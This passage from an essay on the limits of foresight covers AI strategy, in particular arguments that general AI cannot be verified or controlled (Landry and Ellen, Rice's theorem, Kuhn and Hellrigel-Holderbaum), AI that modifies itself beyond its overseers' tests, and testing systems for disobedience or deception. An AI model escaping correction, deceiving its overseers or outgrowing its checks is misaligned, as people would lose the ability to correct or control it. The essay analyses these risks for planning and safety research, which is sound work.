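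To tell whether accuracy levels off or falls to chance, researchers need many forecasts of the same kind at several horizons. If accuracy levels off, the scores at 50, 75 and 100 years should be about the same, and if it is falling to chance, they should keep getting closer to those of a guess. Detecting a small advantage over guessing requires a lot of data, and Tetlock and colleagues had only three new nuclear powers to study. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 55 per cent of the time from one who guesses, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 800 independent forecasts. For a forecaster who is right 51 per cent of the time, they need about 20,000.

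Researchers could use old records to test forecasting rules over longer periods without waiting for the results. Historians have rough estimates of city sizes over many centuries. A researcher could take the largest cities of the year 1000, apply a simple rule such as "large cities stay large", and see how well it predicts the largest cities of 1500 and 2000. This would measure how quickly one kind of pattern fades. But whoever chooses the rule already knows how history turned out. Neighbouring cities also share wars and plagues, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases.

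Tetlock and colleagues suggest avoiding that problem by testing forecasters on simulated battlefields or markets, where researchers can run the same history many times and find the true probability of an event. Researchers could also check whether forecasters can distinguish worlds where small shocks die out from worlds where they grow. The results would apply to real history only as far as the simulation resembled it, and nobody knows how to realistically simulate a thousand years of history.

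A planner mainly needs to know what will happen if she acts and what will happen if she doesn't, but none of these studies scored such conditional forecasts. Poast argues that good forecasts in international relations are conditional. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. Poast thinks this forecast was quite accurate because NATO expanded instead. That seems too generous, since NATO never dissolved and so the prediction was never tested.

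Researchers could test conditional forecasts where chance decides who gets a policy. If a government can afford roads for only half of its villages and chooses them by lottery, forecasters can predict how the two halves will differ after 10, 30 and 60 years, and researchers can later check those predictions. Governments could start such trials now, but the first thousand-year result would arrive in the 3020s, and by then the other villages might have roads too.

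## What these limits mean for AI strategy

Some people who study advanced AI think the limits of foresight rule out building it safely. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, argue that nobody can show that a general AI will stay safe over the long term. Ellen suggests that safe general AI may be as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

### The argument of Landry and Ellen

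Landry and Ellen use "general AI" to mean a system that acts in many domains and can modify itself. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen counts such a system as safe if it leaves conditions on Earth within the range that people need to survive, so even a permanent tyranny could qualify as safe. He defines "long term" as forever in theory and over a thousand years in practice, although elsewhere he puts the practical period at decades to centuries.

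According to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast interview with Landry, predicting a general system requires modeling its inputs, internal workings and outputs, comparing the outputs with a safety standard, and constraining the system when it falls short. Landry thinks each of these steps faces insurmountable barriers.

The argument about AI is largely the complexity argument applied to a machine. Suppose a general AI runs a country's farms. Its inputs include the weather and the wishes of people not yet born. It rewrites its own code as it learns, so a model of today's version will soon be out of date. Its outputs change soils, rivers and diets, which then change its later inputs. Ellen adds that a control system can track only a tiny share of these effects, and that small errors it misses may grow.

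Ellen accepts that every method of control is incomplete, and writes that what matters is whether we can have at least as much control as we need. That seems right, but incomplete prediction doesn't settle whether we can. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. In a discussion under *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen's longer account of the argument, a critic similarly argues that if an AI has good aims and keeps steering towards them, nobody needs to contain all its effects.

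A thermostat works because it measures the temperature it controls, but the companies that first sold chlorofluorocarbons had no reason to monitor the ozone layer. People eventually discovered the damage and phased the gases out. This correction came late, but it worked because people could still change course. Ellen doubts they could do so once machines can maintain themselves without human help.

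### What Rice's theorem rules out

Landry also relies on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmless could also tell whether any program P ever finishes. It would only need to check a program that runs P and then does harm, which is harmless exactly when P never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell whether every program finishes, so no algorithm can always tell whether a program is harmless either. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this reasoning in 2021 to argue that no general test of AI safety is possible, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum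 recount in an essay on predicting AI.

The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is harmless. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that engineers build reliable calculators even though no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like one.

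A safety test can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know". Builders could then run only the programs it approves. This would exclude some harmless programs, but every approval could still be correct. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) claims to prove that no algorithm can certify highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably all at once. A test that sometimes answers "don't know" gives up completeness, so it could still be infallible. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes Alfonseca's use of Rice's theorem.

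The harder problem is whether a powerful AI could ever pass such a test. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a highly intelligent system could probably simulate any program, so its builders would have to show that it won't run one whose behaviour nobody can predict. Large neural networks are also much harder to prove anything about than a calculator, because engineers train them instead of writing them line by line.

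Even a proof about a program's outputs would not establish what those outputs do to people. A calculator that multiplies seven by eight is correct if it displays 56, whatever happens in the world. But whether an AI's recipe for a new fertiliser is safe depends on soil, rivers and human bodies, and perhaps on facts that nobody has discovered, so a proof of its safety would need premises about all of these.

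It is therefore plausible, even without Rice's theorem, that nobody can prove that a general AI will stay safe for a thousand years. Nobody can prove this of a nuclear waste repository either, so American regulators asked for a "reasonable expectation" instead. Requiring proof would also have ruled out printing and the steam engine.

### The missing proof

Critics complain that Landry has not published a proof that others can check. He writes in his own notation, and his reasoning draws on a 517-page book of metaphysics that gives words such as "proof" and "theorem" unusual meanings. One critic who tried to read it argued that anyone demonstrating a scientific fact has to use a clear, standard form, because otherwise nobody can tell a deep argument from an inscrutable one.

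Ellen replies that he never claimed to have a mathematical proof. He and Landry now speak of "formal reasoning", and he says Landry has been working with the researcher Anders Sandberg to express part of the argument as a mathematical model. He also thinks his critics misplace the burden of proof. He argues that the people who want to build a general AI should have to show that it is safe, because nobody has shown that people can control one and a mistake could kill everyone.

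That is a reasonable position on the burden of proof, but it isn't a reason to believe that control is impossible. Physicists dismiss perpetual motion machines because such machines would break a law that has survived many tests, and Ellen has no comparable law about AI.

### Predicting what an AI will decide

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue on different grounds that predicting AI behaviour may be an insoluble problem, and they think it is more basic than the problem of giving an AI the right aims. They say that knowing a trained system's aim is itself a prediction. This is their answer to the objection that we needn't predict the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because we know that its aim is to win. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to seek out red, in which case it might start painting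 the floor red once someone gives it paint.

Their main argument has three steps:

1. No intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons.
2. If a fairly simple procedure could predict for certain whether an AI will decide to do something harmful, the AI could run the procedure on itself and know the answer before weighing the reasons.
3. So there is no such procedure.

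The first step resembles Popper's claim that no predictor can predict its own future results. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer this step as an intuition and admit that they can't derive it from anything more basic. They consider two ways around the second step. Engineers might stop the AI from reading its own code, or use a procedure too complex for it to run. They don't find either very promising, since nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that can't learn this one thing, and a sufficiently complex procedure might itself be intelligent enough to need checking.

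The argument applies only when safety depends on what the AI decides. A chess program may search millions of positions, but if its last step is to discard illegal moves, we can be certain that it will never play one. Restrictions of this kind may help with an AI that only answers questions of a fixed type, but they help much less with one that can do anything a person can do with a computer, because nobody can list the harmful actions in advance.

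Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument does not rule out probabilistic predictions. A person can be fairly sure that she won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. They still doubt that such predictions are enough for AI, because the stakes are so high that they would want a guaranteed margin of error, which nobody can yet provide. They also cite a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If an overseer has to be about as complex as the AI it oversees, it may be just as dangerous. A useful model can leave most things out, as a thermostat can regulate a room's temperature without a model of the furniture, but it is hard to know what an overseer of AI can safely leave out.

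### Cowen's comparison with printing

The economist Tyler Cowen also thinks we cannot foresee AI's long-run effects, and he concludes that we should go ahead with it. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) says that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. Printing made the scientific revolution possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he thinks we would still choose it. He says the same of fire. For AI he recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it, but objects to people arguing themselves into believing that disaster is a major concern. He says it is much easier to imagine destruction than to see how the parts of a complicated future might fit together.

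The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that total uncertainty about an outcome is no reason to expect it to be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would conclude that it was safe just because they didn't know what it would do. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want, including killing us, but that wouldn't make the probability of their wanting to kill us 1 per cent, because the length of the list is arbitrary and we have no reason to think its entries are equally likely.

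Past cases don't settle the probability either. Alexander notes that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk close to zero. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human ancestor and, by his account, wiped it out, which suggests a risk close to 100 per cent. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent. He also thinks that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of one half but, as with the coloured book, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

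A better reply to Cowen is that people can recognize a danger without foreseeing the distant future. The Chinese official of the year 1000 could not have foreseen how gunpowder would affect castles, but he could have known that a lamp in the powder store might kill everyone in the building. Engineers can warn that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society.

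Cowen accepts that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly, but thinks that even medium-term predictions fail for technologies as radical as AI. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI catastrophe in the next ten or twenty years is more like the fire in the powder store or the fall of the castles. It is probably somewhere in between. Nobody has seen an AI wipe out a civilisation, so there is no record to learn from. But researchers can test whether existing AI systems disobey or deceive people, while nobody in Gutenberg's time could run tests on the politics of seventeenth-century Europe.

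### Four strategies and the foresight they need

AI strategies differ greatly in how much of the future a planner has to foresee. The table lists four of them, roughly in order from the least foresight required to the most.

| Strategy | What a planner must know | What an error would cost | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a catastrophe within decades | How AI could cause one and what would make it less likely | Wasted effort if the danger is unreal, or many deaths if the measures fail | They can drop needless precautions, but extinction is permanent |
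| Buying time | Whether people will use the time well and whether rivals will slow down too | Years without the benefits of AI, or a lead for someone more reckless | They can end a pause but can't get the years back |
| Keeping later correction possible | Which steps would remove the power to correct mistakes, and who will hold that power | Correction by the wrong people, or none when people need it | Usually, for as long as the power lasts |
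| Fixing values or institutions for good | What people will need, and what will be right, in a thousand years | Harm for as long as the arrangement lasts | Not if it works as intended |

A planner who wants to prevent a catastrophe doesn't need a view about the next thousand years. About eight billion people are alive now, so a measure that lowers by one percentage point the chance that AI kills them all saves 80 million lives in expectation, without counting anyone born later. The planner still has to know that the measure works. Forecasters have misjudged AI even three years ahead, but she can learn as she goes because each new system gives researchers something to test.

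Slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up requires more foresight. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year through better medicine. A five-year delay would then mean 50 million more deaths, and would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of losing all eight billion people by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Whether it would depends on what researchers do with the five years and on whether their rivals also wait.

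A delay also helps only if it leads to something better than the danger it postponed. If Landry and Ellen are right that no amount of research can make general AI safe, a pause only puts off the disaster, and people need a ban that never fails. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think this possibility deserves serious study, point out that such a ban would be hard to enforce. By 2035 a personal computer may be as powerful as a supercomputer was when they wrote, so governments might have to limit home computers or watch what people do with them. If a ban had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. People who reject general AI because nobody can foresee its effects would therefore also need a plan that works for a thousand years.

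Keeping later correction possible means building AI that people can still switch off or retrain, and writing laws that later generations can change. This has some option value, and today's planners don't need to know what later generations should decide, but they do need to know what would take away the choice. An AI that modifies itself is a particular concern because tests of one version may not apply to the next. Testing every new version before it runs would help, if testers could keep up.

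Planners also have to think about who will use the power to correct an AI. A government that can retrain an AI to fix a dangerous fault can also retrain it to spy on the government's opponents. Giving several bodies a veto makes such misuse harder, but it can also prevent a repair when one of them is corrupt or slow. Planners can't foresee which danger will be greater in 300 years, but they can let later generations change the rules.

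Fixing values permanently requires the most foresight, because people would be unable to correct a mistake they noticed later. A narrow rule requires less foresight than a complete constitution. A planner can be more confident that torture will still be wrong in the year 3000 than that a particular system of property or voting will still suit the people living under it. But a permanent ban on torture needs a permanent enforcer, and the planner has to be confident about the enforcer too.

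If Landry and Ellen's argument succeeds, it also counts against the possibility of AI lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could preserve a set of values for millions of years. But if people can't keep a self-modifying AI within bounds for a thousand years, they can't count on it to preserve a constitution for that long. A planner who finds this argument convincing should worry more about extinction or drift than about a permanent AI-run regime.

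### Planning for an unknown date

Which of these strategies deserves the most effort depends partly on when powerful AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord argues against planning around a single date. He forecasts the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong aims. His median date is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

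The range is so wide partly because well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. Many are also unsure of their own forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work. Yet he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will have arrived by then, and his 80 per cent range extends beyond 2050.

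Ord warns against two mistakes that officials might make when they hear that the date of advanced AI's arrival is uncertain. They might pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or they might wait until the date becomes clear, when only hasty and blunt measures would be left. He recommends that governments hedge by preparing more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify.

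Ord also thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects. He gives powerful AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A book that takes five years to have any influence therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if it were certain to come in time. If that full value is 10, the book is still worth 8, which makes it a better choice than a quicker project worth 6.

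When powerful AI arrives also affects which plans will still make sense. Ord gives the example of American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which might keep China behind if powerful AI comes soon. But by 2035, China would have had 13 years to develop its own chip industry, and the limits might have helped it get ahead. He therefore suggests relying less on the companies and politicians in charge today.

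Planning for a broad range of dates is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive. It doesn't protect a planner against errors that all the experts share, and the forecasters asked about AI in 2022 mostly erred in the same direction. It also doesn't address what will happen in the centuries afterwards.

### Planning across scenarios

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, recommends scenario planning because neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters predict AI reliably. In one tournament, the two groups debated the risk of extinction for months and still disagreed about as much as before. In scenario planning, planners choose a few uncertain features of the world, combine their possible values into several scenarios, and test a strategy against them, as in robust decision-making.

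One of the group's examples combines when powerful AI might arrive with how hard it might be to make safe. It might arrive in about five years, in about twenty years, or not for the foreseeable future, and making it safe might be easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible. This gives nine scenarios, and the value of buying time depends on both features together. Buying time looks best if AI is five years away and safety is moderately hard, because a few more years of research could then be enough to make it safe. If safety is easy, delay mainly postpones the benefits. If it is nearly impossible, a short delay achieves little unless people use it to arrange a longer one.

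The number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study with 14 features and 47 possible values in total, which produce 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers reduced these to four scenarios by asking experts which values they expected. But those four scenarios depend on the accuracy of the experts' forecasts, and scenario planning was supposed to avoid relying on forecasts.

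Any list of scenarios will leave out some futures. A planner who drew up nine scenarios in 2016 could not have included transformers, the design behind today's language models, because nobody had invented them yet. Her scenarios would still have been useful, since "powerful AI in about twenty years" covers many possible designs, but a rule for testing the designs of 2016 would have been much less useful.

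Convergence Analysis also asks planners to describe success as well as disaster, and to check whether the success would last. If people reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe to 1 per cent a year and keep it there, the total risk over a century is about 63 per cent. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a fiftieth every year, the total never rises above about 39 per cent. The group suggests that people might first settle for a plan that gives them time to develop one that keeps reducing the risk.

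### The long-run effects of caution

Cautious strategies have distant effects too. A five-year pause would change which companies survive, who wins elections and, within a few generations, who is alive. Cowen similarly writes that "ongoing stasis" isn't an option, because major historical change will resume whether or not anyone builds AI.

Many of the pause's effects depend on coincidences, so our cluelessness about them is simple, but others are systematic. Companies might keep buying chips during a pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. Countries that ignored the pause might gain power that lasts for centuries. But governments might also learn from a successful pause how to cooperate on later dangers. Nobody knows how to add up these effects over a thousand years. DiGiovanni had a similar problem with AI control research, which he could make come out good or bad using estimates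 he considered reasonable.

The objection is sound against anyone who claims to know that caution is best for the whole future. It is weaker against someone who wants to keep people alive over the next few decades, because she isn't relying on distant effects. She can also point out that extinction removes every later chance to correct a mistake, while a pause removes only some. That doesn't show that a pause has better total consequences, and someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live may still be unable to tell whether it does.

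### Whether AI would extend foresight

More capable AI might help people see further ahead. It could read everything published and find facts that planners have missed, such as Papin's early suggestion of a steamboat. That would uncover many unknown unknowns. It could also run far more scenarios than a human team and look for those where a plan fails.

AI would help least with chaos. In the earlier weather example, measurements a million times more accurate extended the forecast by only 40 days, and the same limit would apply to an AI's forecasts. Popper's argument also applies, since an AI could not describe a future discovery without making that discovery itself.

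AI might speed up research so much that planners can't see as many years ahead. Suppose planners today can anticipate roughly the next ten years of discoveries, and AI helps them anticipate twenty years' worth at today's pace. If AI also makes research ten times as fast, those discoveries will arrive within two years. The planners would foresee more discoveries than before, but only two years ahead instead of ten.

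Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that a system becomes harder to predict as it becomes more intelligent. If so, a government with an excellent AI forecaster may predict no better than before, because the companies and other governments it is trying to predict have excellent AIs too. Similarly, financial traders have much better tools than they did a century ago and still struggle to beat one another.

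AI would make the future easier to predict if someone used it to enforce the kind of static society Deutsch describes, but few people would accept such a society for the sake of better predictions.

Planners would also need a way to tell whether an AI's long-range forecasts were any good, and they can't wait a thousand years to check. One possible test is to train a model only on texts written before a certain date, such as 1900, and ask it about the century that followed. Its answers couldn't draw on hindsight, as a historian's could, provided no later text had slipped into its training data. Researchers could ask it thousands of questions at horizons of 10, 50 and 100 years and measure how fast its accuracy fell. Far less text survives from earlier centuries, so a model trained on it would have less information than people had at the time, and a model with a cutoff of the year 1000 would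 have very little to train on.
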